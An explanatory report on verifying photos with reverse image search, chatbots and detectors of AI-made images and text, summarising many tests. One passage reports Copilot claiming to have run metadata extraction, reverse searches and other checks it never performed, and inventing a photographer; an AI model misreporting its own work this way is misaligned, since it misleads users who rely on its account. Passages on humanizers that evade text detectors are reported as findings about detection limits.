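A reverse image search engine turns a picture into a fingerprint, a list of numbers calculated from its colours, shapes and textures, and looks for similar fingerprints among the pictures it has indexed. In one of the simplest methods, a program shrinks the picture to a grid of 8 by 8 grey squares, then writes 1 for each square that is brighter than average and 0 for the rest. A resized copy might differ from the original in two or three of the 64 digits, while an unrelated picture would differ in about half. Commercial services use much richer fingerprints, and Google Lens computes them with neural networks, so checking a picture with Lens also relies on AI. But Lens returns pictures with links to the pages they appear on, and most people can see whether two pictures are the same photograph, so a layperson can usually spot a bad match.

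According to CJR's *Why AI Models Are Bad at Verifying Photos* (2025), most of the chatbots that the Tow Center tested in 2025 instead described the picture in words, searched the web for those words and refined the search until they reached an answer. But one description fits many photos. OpenAI's o4-mini-high mistook a house wrecked by the 2023 earthquake in Morocco for a shelled kitchen in Ukraine, because both photos show a partly collapsed kitchen ceiling. A description can also fit a false claim. *LEMMA* (2024) gives the example of a picture that supposedly showed the benefits of new solar panels in Germany. Matching the image itself revealed that it was an old promotional image.

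The fact-checking system in *AIC CTU@AVerImaTeC* (2026) combines the two methods. It runs a Google Lens search and gives the matching pages to a language model, with their titles, dates and addresses. But a chatbot's answer often doesn't make clear whether the chatbot found the photo itself or only something that fits the description. To check, the user can ask for a link to a page that contains the photo and open it.

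### The Tow Center's ten photographs

In August 2025 the Tow Center reported on a test of seven chatbots: two versions of ChatGPT (o4-mini-high and GPT-5 Thinking), Perplexity, Grok, Gemini, Claude and Copilot. It asked them whether each of ten news photos was real and where it came from. Photojournalists had taken all ten, and a fact-checker could have found the answers fairly quickly by following links from a reverse image search. Only 14 of the 280 answers (5%) correctly named the place, date and photographer. GPT-5 did best, with just over a quarter of its answers correct, partly because it sometimes seemed to run a real reverse image search.

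The chatbots were best at identifying places, worse at dates and worst at photographers. Someone who only wants to know whether a photo shows today's flood doesn't need the photographer's name, so the 5%, which is based on a strict standard, understates how often the answers would have helped.

One of the photos, which Alberto Saiz took for the Associated Press, shows people walking through flooded streets in Valencia, Spain, on 30 October 2024. Google's reverse image search returned news articles that had published it, many with a clear credit. Perplexity instead used visual clues: a number plate format that suggested Spain, stucco and exposed stone that suggested southern Europe, and muddy brown water that fitted the Valencia floods. It identified the event and date, then searched for photographers who had covered the flood and correctly named Saiz. This was the only one of the ten photos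 that Perplexity's Pro search got right.

Grok picked up many of the same clues but also relied heavily on a shirt that read "Venice Beach". It narrowed the location to Venice Beach in California or Venice in Italy, and chose Italy because the other clues looked European. Grok read the shirt correctly but mistakenly treated the words as evidence of where the wearer was standing, an error that better image recognition would not have prevented.

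Copilot's answer about a photo of an earthquake in Myanmar described checks that it had not run. It claimed to have extracted the file's metadata, although the upload was a screenshot that had none. It also claimed to have searched Google Lens, TinEye and Yandex, used a Bellingcat shadow-analysis tool, and looked up US copyright records. According to the answer, these checks confirmed that a John Smith had taken the photo at Saint Basil's Cathedral in Moscow in June 2025. Real checks of this kind would have been quite good evidence, because several of them could fail independently. A reader can't tell from the answer alone that Copilot made them up, but she can run the photo through Google Lens in a few seconds.

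Every chatbot also called at least one of the ten real photos AI-made, and o4-mini-high did this with six. Sometimes a chatbot judged a downloaded photo AI-made and a screenshot of the same photo real, or the reverse. GPT-5 rejected a Reuters photographer's picture of destruction in Gaza, saying that "a thorough reverse search" had not found it in reputable outlets, where such a striking scene would probably appear. The argument is reasonable, but its premise is false, since reputable outlets had published all ten photos.

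Because every photo was real, the test couldn't measure how often the chatbots detect fakes. A chatbot that called every photo real would have made no mistakes about authenticity.

### What newer models still miss

Newer models have replaced those in the Tow Center's test, so its scores are mostly out of date. The closest equivalent to a 2026 retest is Full Fact's trial of Grok, ChatGPT and Gemini. Of the 39 major errors Full Fact lists, 32 concern photos or videos. Chatbots accepted AI-made pictures of a broken Ryanair cabin window and of Earth from the Artemis II mission as real, and they attached real footage to the wrong events. Only one model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, wrongly called genuine footage AI-made. The errors mostly went in the opposite direction from those in the Tow Center's test, probably because Full Fact mostly checks false claims. OpenAI objected that the questions contained links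 to social media posts instead of the image files. The objection is serious because a chatbot that couldn't open a link may never have received the picture.

*MM-VeriAgent* (September 2026) tested whether models could identify which kind of falsehood, if any, a picture and its text contained. GPT-5.5 was right 71.8% of the time. A much smaller open model improved from 34.3% to 70.4% after the researchers gave it checking tools and trained it by trial and error to use them. As with political claims, access to evidence made a large difference.

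For *Mandela-Bench*, Bao, Gao and colleagues (2026) edited well-known pictures, in most cases to contradict one known fact. One edit added the writer Karl May, who died in 1912, to a scene from the 1942 film *Casablanca*. When told to compare each picture with its background knowledge, GPT-5.6 flagged 61% of the edited images and accepted 92% of the untouched ones. If 10% of the famous photos a person checks are edited, a verdict of "authentic" from GPT-5.6 lowers the chance that a photo is edited from 10% to about 4.5%.

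The models often seemed to rely on their memory of the original picture. Bao and colleagues replaced the faces of public figures in familiar photos and asked who was in them. Kimi-K3, a large Chinese model, still named the original person in 62% of its responses. In cases where it rejected the new face when shown the face alone, it still judged the full picture authentic 64% of the time. In a separate test on other edits, all 21 models identified more of the edits when the researchers cropped away the familiar composition and stated the true event and date. Reverse image search, by contrast, works better on famous photos, because the original is easier to find and compare with the edited copy.

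Current models also make basic perceptual mistakes. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them, or what colours certain letters in a neon sign are. The five best models got 96% to 98% right on a single try. The study also grouped the questions into families of four close variants and measured how often a model was consistently right across the variants and repeated attempts. By this measure, the five best averaged 85.8%. The top scorer reached 92.4%. *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* (Faisal, 2026) identifies it as GPT-6.2 Astra.

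Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers in Kelly and colleagues' test, and extra reasoning helped far less with perception than with text. The 73% is a share of the errors, and the best models made few overall. The researchers also built the test from questions that at least one of five models had already got wrong. But a photo check can depend on one small detail, such as the lettering on a uniform, and a model that usually reads such details correctly may still misread that one.

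Models also share many of their visual mistakes. In *HumanSightBench* (2026), eight models all failed the same 16% of 2,876 visual questions on each of three attempts, and the same 62% of counting questions. These figures exclude GPT-6 Astra, which was added later and came first in about half of the visual skills tested. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026) tested 24 models and sorted their failures by cause. When at least five models failed a task, typically 80% of those models failed for the same reason. If one chatbot has miscounted the people in a crowd photo, a second chatbot is therefore a poor check.

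### When there is no earlier copy

Reverse image search can't find the original of a photo that has never been online, and a chatbot's ability to interpret clues is most useful for such photos. In June 2025, Bellingcat, a group that investigates using publicly available material, tested 20 AI models on 25 of its own holiday photos from every continent. It compared them with Google Lens, which may find other people's pictures of the same place even if it can't find a particular holiday photo. A few ChatGPT models did better than Lens, and the rest of the models did worse. The Map Room's *AI Chatbots and Geolocation* (2025) describes the ChatGPT models' lead as small.

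Bellingcat repeated the test two months later with newer models, leaving out five photos it had since published. It scored each answer from 0 (no attempt) to 10 (an accurate and specific place), according to *Updated Test of 24 LLMs for Geolocation*, GIJN's repost of Bellingcat's article. Google's AI Mode did best. GPT-5 did considerably worse than the older o4-mini-high, which OpenAI had withdrawn by then, so a newer model isn't necessarily better at this task.

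One photo showed a hotel on the shore at Noordwijk in the Netherlands, with a Ferris wheel behind the dunes. Most of the older models identified the country correctly, but many placed the photo in Scheveningen, another Dutch resort with a Ferris wheel. GPT-5's Thinking and Pro versions placed it on a beach in France, and only AI Mode identified Noordwijk. A layperson could rule out Scheveningen by looking at pictures of the resort, because its wheel stands on a pier and the one in the photo stands among dunes.

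The best way to use a chatbot on a photo with no earlier copy is probably to look for clues. Mike Caulfield told the Tow Center that the value lies in getting "a place or a clue you can go verify". The clues may be poorer for some parts of the world. *From Pixels to Places* (2025), a test of ten models, found that they located photos from North America and Western Europe better than those from underrepresented regions, and that success depended largely on urban scenes and landmarks. Even a correct location doesn't give the date, so a real photo of the right street may still show last year's protest.

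### What a match proves

A photo that appeared online in 2023 can't show something that happened this morning. One reliably dated older copy is enough to refute a claim that it does, however many new posts repeat the claim. The photo may be much older than the earliest copy found. A page's date can also mislead, because publishers sometimes add new pictures to old pages. A photo agency's entry, with a caption and credit, is usually better evidence than a blog's date.

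An earlier copy can also expose an edit. *AMMeBa* (2024), a survey of fact-checks about images and other media, describes an unaltered original as compelling evidence of manipulation. A layperson can compare the two pictures, but she still needs a reason to think the older one is the original. If AI generated the whole image, there is no original to find.

Matches from a reverse image search are weak evidence that a caption is *true*. A popular fake has copies all over the web, and fifty posts with the same caption may all come from one person who made it up.

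A reverse image search that finds no match proves very little, because search engines have indexed only some of the pictures online. In *Retrieval Augmented Verification for Zero-Shot Detection of Multimodal Disinformation* (2024), reverse searches returned results for only about 70% of a set of published news photos. Suppose that one in ten doubtful photos is AI-made, and that a search finds 70% of the real ones and none of the AI-made ones. By Bayes' rule, finding no match raises the chance that a photo is AI-made from 10% to 27%. If witnesses took the real photos only minutes ago, a search finds almost none of those either, so the chance stays at about 10%.

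Videos are harder still, because search engines don't reliably index the frames inside them. *When Seeing Is Not Believing* (2026) took 16 frames from each video and ran each frame through Google Lens. This found the source video 26% of the time, while repeated text searches for the people, places and events in the videos found it up to 60% of the time. A chatbot can help write those text searches, but the user still needs to open any video they find and compare it with the one being checked.

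### The summary above the matches

Google Lens now often shows an AI Overview above its matches, so a person who runs a reverse image search may read a chatbot-style answer first. Lens used to show an overview only when the user asked a question about the picture, but Android Authority reports that Google has dropped this requirement.

Full Fact's *Google Lens's AI overviews shared misleading information about images* (2025) describes errors in the overviews for at least ten misleading clips. Four overviews repeated the false caption circulating with the clip. One placed a crowd on Dover Beach in England, as the social media posts did, though the video appears to show a beach in Goa, India. Another misidentified a plane taking off from Heathrow in 2024 as the Air India aircraft that crashed in June 2025. The answers also changed from one search to the next. For two frames from the same few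 moments of a video game, one overview described an air defence system and the other a SpaceX rocket launch.

Google replied that the search results were at fault, because Lens had found pages that combined the right picture with false information. That may well be true, but then the overview can share an error with the post the user is checking. GhanaFact found an overview in which every point came from one news site, which had reused an old image to illustrate a new crash.

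The matches below the overview are usually more useful. A user can open several and look for the oldest dated copy, a photographer's credit, or a version with a different caption. Captions that give different places or dates are a reason to keep looking. Google's *3 new ways to check images and sources online* describes another tool, Fact Check Explorer, where users can upload an image to see whether a fact-check has featured it and how its context has changed over time.

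The overview's links are also worth opening. After a stabbing on a British train in November 2025, Lens described an AI-made picture of an injured man as a still from a BBC News report and linked to a BBC article, according to Full Fact's *Grok and Google Lens AI overviews claim fake imagery shows Huntingdon train* (2025). The article covered the attack but did not include the picture.

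## Detectors of AI-made images and text

A reverse image search can't find an original for a picture that AI generated from scratch, so people who suspect such a picture often turn to a detector. A detector can help show whether AI made an item, but not whether a claim is true, as the genuine photo of the old tablet recall showed. Its verdict matters to a claim's truth only when the item is offered as evidence for the claim. If a photo of crates at an incinerator is AI-made, it is not evidence of a recall, but the recall may still have happened.

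### How developers train a detector

Developers collect many real items and many AI-made ones, label them, and train a model to tell the two groups apart. The model gives each new item a score, usually between 0 and 1, and the developers choose a threshold above which an item counts as AI-made.

Training a detector on real and AI-made examples can go wrong if the two groups differ in some irrelevant way. If most of the real photos were small and most of the AI images large, the model could learn to sort by size. Gushchin, Abud and colleagues (2026) explain in *NTIRE 2026 Challenge on Robust AI-Generated Image Detection in the Wild* how the organisers of a public competition avoided this. They had AI models describe real photos, turned the descriptions into prompts for image generators, and matched the results to the real photos in size, shape and compression. Pangram, a commercial text detector,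 learns from human texts and AI texts that closely match them, according to *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable* (2026).

Many detectors of AI-made images rely on traces too faint for people to see. Older generators, known as GANs, enlarge a small grid of numbers into a picture, which can leave regular patterns in the fine detail, including a faint checkerboard. Diffusion models start from random noise and remove it step by step, which leaves other traces. Many newer detectors build on large vision models, which also respond to what the picture shows.

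In text, the simplest trace is predictability. A language model assigns a probability to each word given the words before it, and the simplest detectors average the logarithms of these probabilities:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p(w_i \mid w_1,\dots,w_{i-1})$$

Some detectors measure how predictable a text's words are on average and treat high predictability as a sign of AI, because chatbots tend to choose likely words. But people also write predictably, especially in formal prose or in a second language. Pangram instead uses a neural network trained on labelled examples. Sources differ on how its rival GPTZero works. The research organisation Epoch AI writes that GPTZero relies on predictability and on how much it varies across a text, while *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable* describes GPTZero as a neural classifier like Pangram.

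These traces are accidental, unlike a watermark such as Google's SynthID, which the developer adds on purpose. A new generator may leave different traces from the ones a detector has learned. Compression discards fine detail, resizing blurs neighbouring pixels, and cropping can remove the part of the picture with the clearest traces. Paraphrasing a text replaces the words that the detector measures.

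### What the score means

The woman with the heartburn tablets got a score of "3% likely AI" for her photo. Unless the developers adjusted the scores to match real frequencies, using photos like hers, she can't assume, as she naturally might, that about three in a hundred photos with that score are AI-made.

The same detector score can mean different things for different kinds of text. In *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, Jabarian and Imas (2025) calculated the threshold that best separated human from AI writing for each kind. For Pangram it was 0.002 for restaurant reviews and 1.0 for novels, so a score of 0.5 would have pointed to AI for a review and to a human for a novel. *Claiming to Detect AI-Written Texts* (2026) points out that Pangram's percentage is not a measured share of AI-written text, though a reader could easily take 60% to mean that AI wrote 60% of an essay.

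The threshold also determines which mistakes a detector makes. *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing* (2026) set its main threshold so that 99% of human-written abstracts scored below it, for a false positive rate of 1%. A higher threshold would wrongly flag fewer human texts but miss more AI texts.

Many studies avoid choosing a threshold by reporting the AUC, which is the probability that a randomly chosen AI item scores higher than a randomly chosen real one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and an AUC of 1 is perfect. But a high AUC doesn't guarantee good verdicts. A detector that gives every real photo a score of 0.01 and every AI image a score of 0.02 has a perfect AUC, yet with a threshold of 0.5 it would call them all real.

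### Why most alarms can be false

Suppose a detector correctly classifies 75% of real images and 75% of AI-made images, and 5% of the images in a feed are AI-made. Of 10,000 images, 500 are AI-made, and the detector flags 375 of them. It also flags a quarter of the 9,500 real images, or 2,375. Only 375 of the 2,750 flagged images, or about 14%, are AI-made.

In general, if $b$ is the base rate, $t$ the share of AI images that the detector flags and $f$ its false positive rate, Bayes' rule gives

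$$P(\text{AI-made} \mid \text{flagged}) = \frac{tb}{tb + f(1-b)}$$

| Accuracy on both real and AI images | Share of images that are AI-made | Alarms that are right | Unflagged images that are AI-made |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 5% | 14% | 1.7% |
| 75% | 50% | 75% | 25% |
| 99% | 5% | 84% | 0.05% |
| 99% | 50% | 99% | 1% |

If 5% of images are AI-made, calling every image real would be right 95% of the time, which is more often than the 75%-accurate detector. But people rarely check random images from their feed; they check the ones they find suspicious. If 30% of those are AI-made, 56% of the images the detector flags will be AI-made.

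Real data from university admissions also show that the share of a detector's alarms that are false depends on how many people use AI. Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026), in *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized*, ran GPTZero on essays from nearly 7,500 applications to an American master's programme. In the three admissions cycles before ChatGPT could have had much influence, it flagged at least one essay from about 0.8% of applicants, and practically all of those alarms must have been false. In 2025 it flagged 56% of applicants. If it still wrongly flagged no more than 0.8% of applicants, at most about one alarm in 70 was false.

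### Image detectors off the shelf

Ren, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How well are open sourced AI-generated image detection models out-of-the-box*, tested freely available detectors as their developers had released them, without any retraining. The study, from February 2026, covered 16 methods in 23 versions. Its 12 datasets contained 2.6 million images from 291 generators, though the researchers ran the detectors on smaller samples. The best method was right 75.0% of the time on average and the worst 37.5%. (One of the paper's tables gives the best method 78.0%, after leaving out two of its versions.)

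Random guessing would score about 50% on a test with equal numbers of real and AI images. Ren and colleagues describe their samples as balanced, yet one detector scored 99.8% on one dataset and 3.2% on another. A score of 3.2% would be very strange on a balanced test, so some of the datasets probably consisted mostly of AI images, which a detector that usually answers "real" would get wrong. The 75.0% is therefore not quite the same as the "75% right on both classes" in the table above.

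The detectors did worst on images from new generators. On average, they recognised 87% of images from ProGAN, an early GAN, but only 24% from Midjourney v7 and 18% from Adobe's Firefly v4. Average accuracy fell from about 79% for generators released in 2020 and 2021 to about 38% for those from 2024. However, a few detectors remained nearly perfect on many recent generators, while others failed almost completely. The detectors' ranking also changed so much between datasets that success on one was often a poor predictor of success on another. Ren and colleagues tested no commercial products and date their results to mid-2024, so current paid tools may do considerably better.

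Li, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Is Artificial Intelligence Generated Image Detection a Solved Problem?*, report accuracy on real and AI images separately, which helps with the base-rate problem. For their benchmark, AIGIBench, they trained 11 detectors on the same images, made by ProGAN and an early version of Stable Diffusion, and tested them on 25 sets of images. The best detector, SAFE, was right 79.9% of the time overall, with 96.8% on real images but only 63.0% on AI ones. Another, CLIPDetection, was right 72.5% of the time, with 73.3% on real images and 71.5% on AI ones. Their overall scores are fairly close, but if 5% of images were AI-made, about half of the images SAFE flagged as AI-made would actually be so, compared with only 12% of those CLIPDetection flagged.

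SAFE rarely flags real images as fake, but that is less useful if it misses most of the fakes a person encounters. It caught 16.4% of the AI images that Li and colleagues collected from X, Facebook and Reddit. CLIPDetection caught the most, 55.5%, but it also flagged 46.7% of the real images in that test, so it did little better than chance.

After strong JPEG compression, which is common when people share pictures, nine of the 11 detectors caught fewer than 8% of AI images. SAFE labeled every image as real, which raised its average accuracy on real images to 100% but meant that a "real" verdict gave no evidence that a picture was real.

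The way a detector fits a picture to its input size can greatly affect its accuracy. The detector SAFE correctly identified 63.3% of real images when it shrank each picture, and 96.8% when it cropped each one at full resolution instead. With cropping, its accuracy on AI images fell slightly, from 66.5% to 63.0%. Li and colleagues suggest that cropping preserves the fine texture of real photos but may remove some traces of generation, for example at edges. A person who uploads a screenshot or a cropped copy may get a different score from someone who uploads the original file.

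Better training helps detectors identify AI images on social media. Konstantinidou, Karageorgiou and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating the Challenges of AI-Generated Image Detection in the Wild*, collected 10,000 real and AI images from Facebook, Instagram, LinkedIn and X (the ITW-SM dataset). A detector called RINE, which already had other improvements, reached an AUC of 0.84 on these images when trained on a standard research dataset and 0.98 when trained on images posted to Twitter. The EU-funded team raised the AUC of several existing detectors by an average of 27% through changes to their training and design. This suggests that many of the failures in the other studies come from outdated or unrealistic training images and that developers can fix them, though the fixes may last only until new generators arrive.

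In *MIRAGE*, Huang, Lin and colleagues (2026) also built a benchmark from AI images found online and checked by human experts, and added images that several generators had produced together. The researchers, who work at Alibaba, trained a model that can either judge an image quickly or reason about it at length. It beat the leading detectors by 5% on the team's own benchmark and by 10% on public ones, even though models often do better on tests designed by their own team.

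### Why competition winners do better

The NTIRE competition used images from 42 generators and altered them with 36 kinds of transformation, such as blurring, compression and cropping. More than 500 people registered, and 20 teams submitted valid final entries. The winning team, from the Chinese company Ant Group, had an AUC of 0.997 on untouched images and 0.972 on distorted ones. These scores look much better than the 75% that Ren and colleagues found, partly because they measure something different.

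If the scores of real and AI images follow bell curves of equal width, a detector with an AUC of 0.972 can classify about 91% of each class correctly at its best single threshold. When 5% of images are AI-made, only about 35% of the images it flags are AI-made. For the untouched images, the same calculation gives 98% and 68%. A stricter threshold would produce fewer false alarms but miss more AI images. The winner is clearly better than the free tools, but the difference would be smaller in use than the AUC suggests.

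The rest of the advantage comes mainly from preparation. The organisers gave the teams training images from 20 open-source generators and kept most of the newest and commercial generators for the later tests. But teams could add their own data, and the winners collected millions of images, including some from recent commercial generators such as Seedream and Nano Banana Pro. The test included images from other versions of both. Teams also had code for distorting their training images in much the same way as the organisers did, and one team added three more distortions after looking at the validation images.

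The top two entries also used a lot of computing power. The winner, from Ant Group, combined six large vision models. The runner-up, from Ant International, used two with seven billion parameters each and processed about two images per second on an expensive data-centre chip. A free website is unlikely to use that much computing power on each upload. Lower-ranked detectors were much less robust. The ninth-placed team's had an AUC of 0.995 on untouched images, almost as good as the winner's, but only 0.834 on distorted ones.

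A competition also ends on a fixed date, whereas a detector in public use must handle images from every generator released afterwards. A person choosing a detector should therefore look for a recent test that uses shared or compressed images and reports separate error rates for real and AI-made ones.

### Text detectors and false accusations

The best commercial text detectors do much better than the free image tools, at least on ordinary text. Jabarian and Imas tested three of them on 1,992 human passages from before 2020 and on matching passages written by four AI models. At a threshold of 0.5, Pangram wrongly flagged none of the human passages, Originality.ai 0.1% and GPTZero 0.7%. A free detector trained on text from GPT-2, a model from 2019, wrongly flagged 95% of the human passages. Pangram missed between 1% and 3% of the AI passages, depending on which model wrote them. Originality.ai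 missed 37% of those by Claude Opus 4. Two University of Chicago programmes and Google's cloud research programme funded the study, and the researchers declared no conflicts of interest.

Epoch AI found similar results with newer models. It tested the June 2026 versions of the same three products on 495 human passages of about 500 words. Pangram and GPTZero flagged none, and Originality.ai flagged 19, of which 16 were fiction. Each detector caught at least 99% of the passages that Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote from a simple prompt. Even for a detector that flagged none of the 495 human passages, the actual false positive rate could be as high as about 0.6%. That rate would still be low, but a university that checks 10,000 honest essays could falsely accuse up to about 60 students.

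Two smaller comparisons also favour Pangram and GPTZero. In *Synthetic Sources?* (2026), neither detector misclassified any of the 200 human texts, though the texts came from a public benchmark that the detectors' developers could have trained on. *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs* (2026) ranked Pangram first of seven detectors with a score of 0.982, ahead of GPTZero with 0.909. Originality.ai tied for third and tended to flag too much human text as AI-written.

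Short texts are harder to classify because they contain less evidence. On passages under 50 words, Jabarian and Imas found false positive rates of up to 2.5% for Pangram and 3.3% for GPTZero, both on restaurant reviews. Originality.ai returned no score for some of these passages. Many social media posts are about this short, and giving them no score may be the most sensible response.

Labels for partly AI-written text also produce more false alarms. The 0.8% false positive rate that Isley and colleagues found on essays written before ChatGPT counts only GPTZero's high-confidence "AI" verdicts. The rate for Pangram's "AI" label was 0.3%. Including "mixed" verdicts pushed both rates above 1%, and including GPTZero's less confident verdicts too made its false positive rate per essay about ten times as high. Each applicant submitted several essays, so the detector had several chances to wrongly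 flag the same person. GPTZero gave the researchers free access.

### Non-native writers

Early studies found that detectors often mistook the English of non-native speakers for AI writing, probably because a smaller vocabulary and simpler sentences make text more predictable. In *Style as a Confound*, Park, Jeong and Kim (2026) tested 13 public detectors on academic manuscripts by non-native speakers. On manuscripts from before ChatGPT, false positive rates ranged from 0% to 100%. Four detectors based on word probabilities flagged nearly everything, while Binoculars, which compares the probabilities from two related models, flagged almost nothing.

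The researchers also had a native speaker's edit of each manuscript, which gave them more than 135,000 pairs. Editing raised Fast-DetectGPT's false positive rate from 25% to 32% but lowered that of another detector, MAGE, from 17% to 8%. Each pair had the same author and argument, so the detectors were responding to style. One of the researchers works for Wordvice, the editing company that supplied the manuscripts.

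Park and colleagues' study doesn't show that non-native writers fare worse than native ones, because it included no native writers. Isley and colleagues made that comparison and found no sign that GPTZero wrongly flagged international applicants, or people who had taken an English test, more often than others. The two results are compatible, since Park and colleagues tested no commercial products. Applicants to a competitive American master's programme also write better English than many people a school or employer might check. Non-native writers have good reason to distrust free detectors, but the evidence against the best of the paid ones is now much weaker.

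### Edited and disguised text

Many people now write a draft themselves and have AI improve it. This practice was the main concern of Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues (2026) in *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*. They had Google's Gemini 3 Flash improve the prose of 642 published abstracts. The detector Pangram flagged 64% of the improved abstracts from 2013–15 and 80% of those from 2023–25. Another detector, GPTZero, flagged 38% and 49%, respectively. Pangram gave the researchers access to its software.

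These flags are correct if a school wants to know whether AI changed the wording, because the prompt asked for a rewrite and not only for grammar corrections. The score doesn't show whether the student did the thinking. Pangram also excludes AI translations from its intended use, as *Claiming to Detect AI-Written Texts* notes, so its results may be unreliable for someone who writes in one language and has AI translate the text.

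Neither detector flagged any of the original abstracts from 2013–15, but Pangram flagged 15% of those from 2023–25 and GPTZero flagged 9%. Pangram's rate was 27% in theology and 2% in chemistry. Karr and colleagues link the high scores to long and academic words and expect more flags outside the sciences. But theologians presumably used such words in 2013 too, and neither detector flagged any of the 74 theology abstracts from that period. Unless the field's style has changed a lot, most of the recent flags probably reflect real use of AI.

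People can buy "humanizers", software that rewrites AI text to evade detectors. After Karr and colleagues ran the AI-written abstracts through one called Undetectable AI, Pangram and GPTZero each missed at least 96% of them. A year earlier, Jabarian and Imas found that Pangram still caught nearly all long passages rewritten by a different humanizer, StealthGPT, while GPTZero missed about half. A detector's success against one humanizer is therefore weak evidence that it will succeed against another.

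Asking a model to imitate a particular writer also sometimes gets its text past detectors, and requires no special software. Epoch AI gave each model five passages by an author and asked for a new piece in the same style. Pangram missed 10% of the imitations, GPTZero 11% and Originality.ai 18%. Scientific writing was the hardest to detect, and Pangram missed nearly half of Gemini's imitations of scientists.

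When a good commercial detector flags a few hundred words of prose as AI-written, that is fairly strong evidence that AI had some part in the wording. A verdict of "human" is weaker evidence that AI had no part, because someone who wanted to hide its use could have done so easily.

### Running a second detector

Suppose that two detectors each correctly classify 75% of AI-made images and 75% of other images, and that 5% of all images are AI-made. If the detectors' errors are independent, 32% of the images that both flag are AI-made, compared with 14% of those flagged by one detector alone. If their errors have a correlation of 0.36, an illustrative value from earlier, the figure is 20%. Treating an image as AI-made when either detector flags it catches more fakes but produces more false alarms. For example, if two independent detectors each wrongly flag 1% of human-written essays, counting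 a flag from either one would wrongly flag about 2%.

Shared training data can give detectors the same blind spots. Li and colleagues trained all 11 of their detectors on the same images, none of which were face swaps, where one person's face is replaced with another's. The best detector caught 23% of the face swaps made with a program called BlendFace, and the other ten each caught 6% or fewer. Someone who ran all 11 would have got at least ten "real" verdicts on most of these fakes.

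But detectors with the same training data don't always fail together. On images from a newer GAN called R3GAN, one of the 11 detectors caught 2% and another caught 99%. Design matters too, and competition teams take advantage of this by combining models they know are different. A layperson usually can't do the same, because commercial developers keep their training data private.

For text, *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025) compared Pangram with GPTZero on 1,000 news articles. GPTZero disagreed with Pangram on 10 of the 500 articles that Pangram had classed as human and 108 of the 500 that it had flagged. Nobody knew who had written the articles, so this doesn't show which detector was right. But in Karr and colleagues' test, GPTZero missed more than twice as much AI text as Pangram, so many of the 108 may well have been GPTZero's misses.

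A second detector helped least where people had tried to evade the first. Pangram and GPTZero each missed at least 96% of the humanized abstracts, so at least 92% must have gotten past both. When both detectors label a text human, that does almost nothing to rule out the use of a humanizer.

Chatbots are usually worse than good detectors at telling whether AI made something. When Karr and colleagues tested GPT-5 Nano, a small and cheap model, it flagged 47% of the abstracts from 2013–15 as AI-written, though all were written by people. On the social media images that Konstantinidou and colleagues collected, Google's Gemma 3 had an AUC of 0.84 without special training, compared with 0.98 for the best detectors. Larger chatbots may do better, but neither study tested them.

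### Can people tell?

Most people are poor at recognising AI-made faces. PetaPixel's *AI-Generated Faces Fool Most People, But Photo Training Improves Detection* (2025) describes a British study of 664 people in which many mistook AI faces for photographs, though five minutes of training helped. People also tend to overestimate how well they do. ANU's *People are overconfident about spotting AI faces, study finds* (2026) describes a test of 125 people, including 36 "super-recognisers", who are exceptionally good at recognising faces.

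The usual advice to look for visible mistakes, such as a sixth finger or mismatched earrings, works less and less well because generators make fewer of them and a fraudster can discard the pictures that contain them. Dawel, George and colleagues tried a different approach in *Training humans to detect AI-generated faces* (PNAS, June 2026). Generators learn from thousands of faces and tend to produce faces close to the average. People rate these faces as more symmetrical, well-proportioned and attractive than real ones, but less distinctive, memorable and expressive. However, they don't reliably use these differences to tell which faces are AI-made.

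*Scientists Think This Is the Best Way to Detect AI Slop Imagery* (Yildirim, 2026) describes the training. The 45 participants first judged a series of faces without help. They then completed six blocks of 96 tasks, in which they learned whether each face was real or AI-made and rated it on qualities such as symmetry or attractiveness. Nobody told them how to use these qualities to spot a fake. When they later judged faces they had not seen in training, all 45 improved, their average accuracy nearly doubled, and the best were almost perfect. Their confidence also began to match their accuracy. A control group ruled out simple practice as the explanation, and the training also worked online.

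Accuracy can't exceed 100%, so if it nearly doubled, participants must have started at roughly 50% or below, which is no better than guessing. The improvement is large for a few hundred quick judgments, but it may not carry over to the pictures people see today. The AI faces in a picture accompanying ANU's *Humans trained to spot AI faces in the battle against deepfake fraud* (2026) come from StyleGAN3, released in 2021. The experiment may have used the same generator. Newer ones may produce less average faces, and anyone can ask them for an asymmetrical or unattractive one. The method also has no obvious use for a photo of a flood or a bombed building.

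With text, experience seems to help. Jabarian and Imas cite research showing that people who often use ChatGPT for writing are good at recognising AI text. In Isley and colleagues' study, five admissions officers with no special training each judged up to 100 essays, half of them AI-written according to GPTZero, and reached an AUC of 0.70. Of the essays they thought were probably AI-written, GPTZero had labelled 68% as AI-written. If only 5% of all the essays had been AI-written, about 10% of the ones they suspected would have been. One officer gave nearly every essay the same rating.

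A trained person may still be a useful second check on a picture of a face, because she relies on different evidence from most detectors. Compression can erase the faint traces a generator leaves, but she can still see how symmetrical the face is. No study here measured whether people and detectors fail on the same pictures, so it is unknown how much their agreement should increase confidence in a verdict.

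## Checks that do not rest on a model's judgment

A detector and a trained person can agree about a picture and both be wrong, because both rely on judgment. Other checks require no such judgment. The batch number on the woman's box of heartburn tablets is either in the regulator's recall notice or not, regardless of how many undated articles are online. She still has to trust the notice, but that takes much less trust than relying on a chatbot's account of it.

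### Waiting for the answer

Goldman calls a statement exoteric if a novice can tell whether it is true, and esoteric if not. An esoteric statement can later become exoteric. His example is a prediction of an eclipse in 2130, which a novice will be able to check on the day. Track records are useful to novices because of this change, since otherwise novices could check only the answers they didn't need an expert for. If someone's esoteric claims keep turning out to be right, a novice can conclude that the person must know something, without learning any astronomy.

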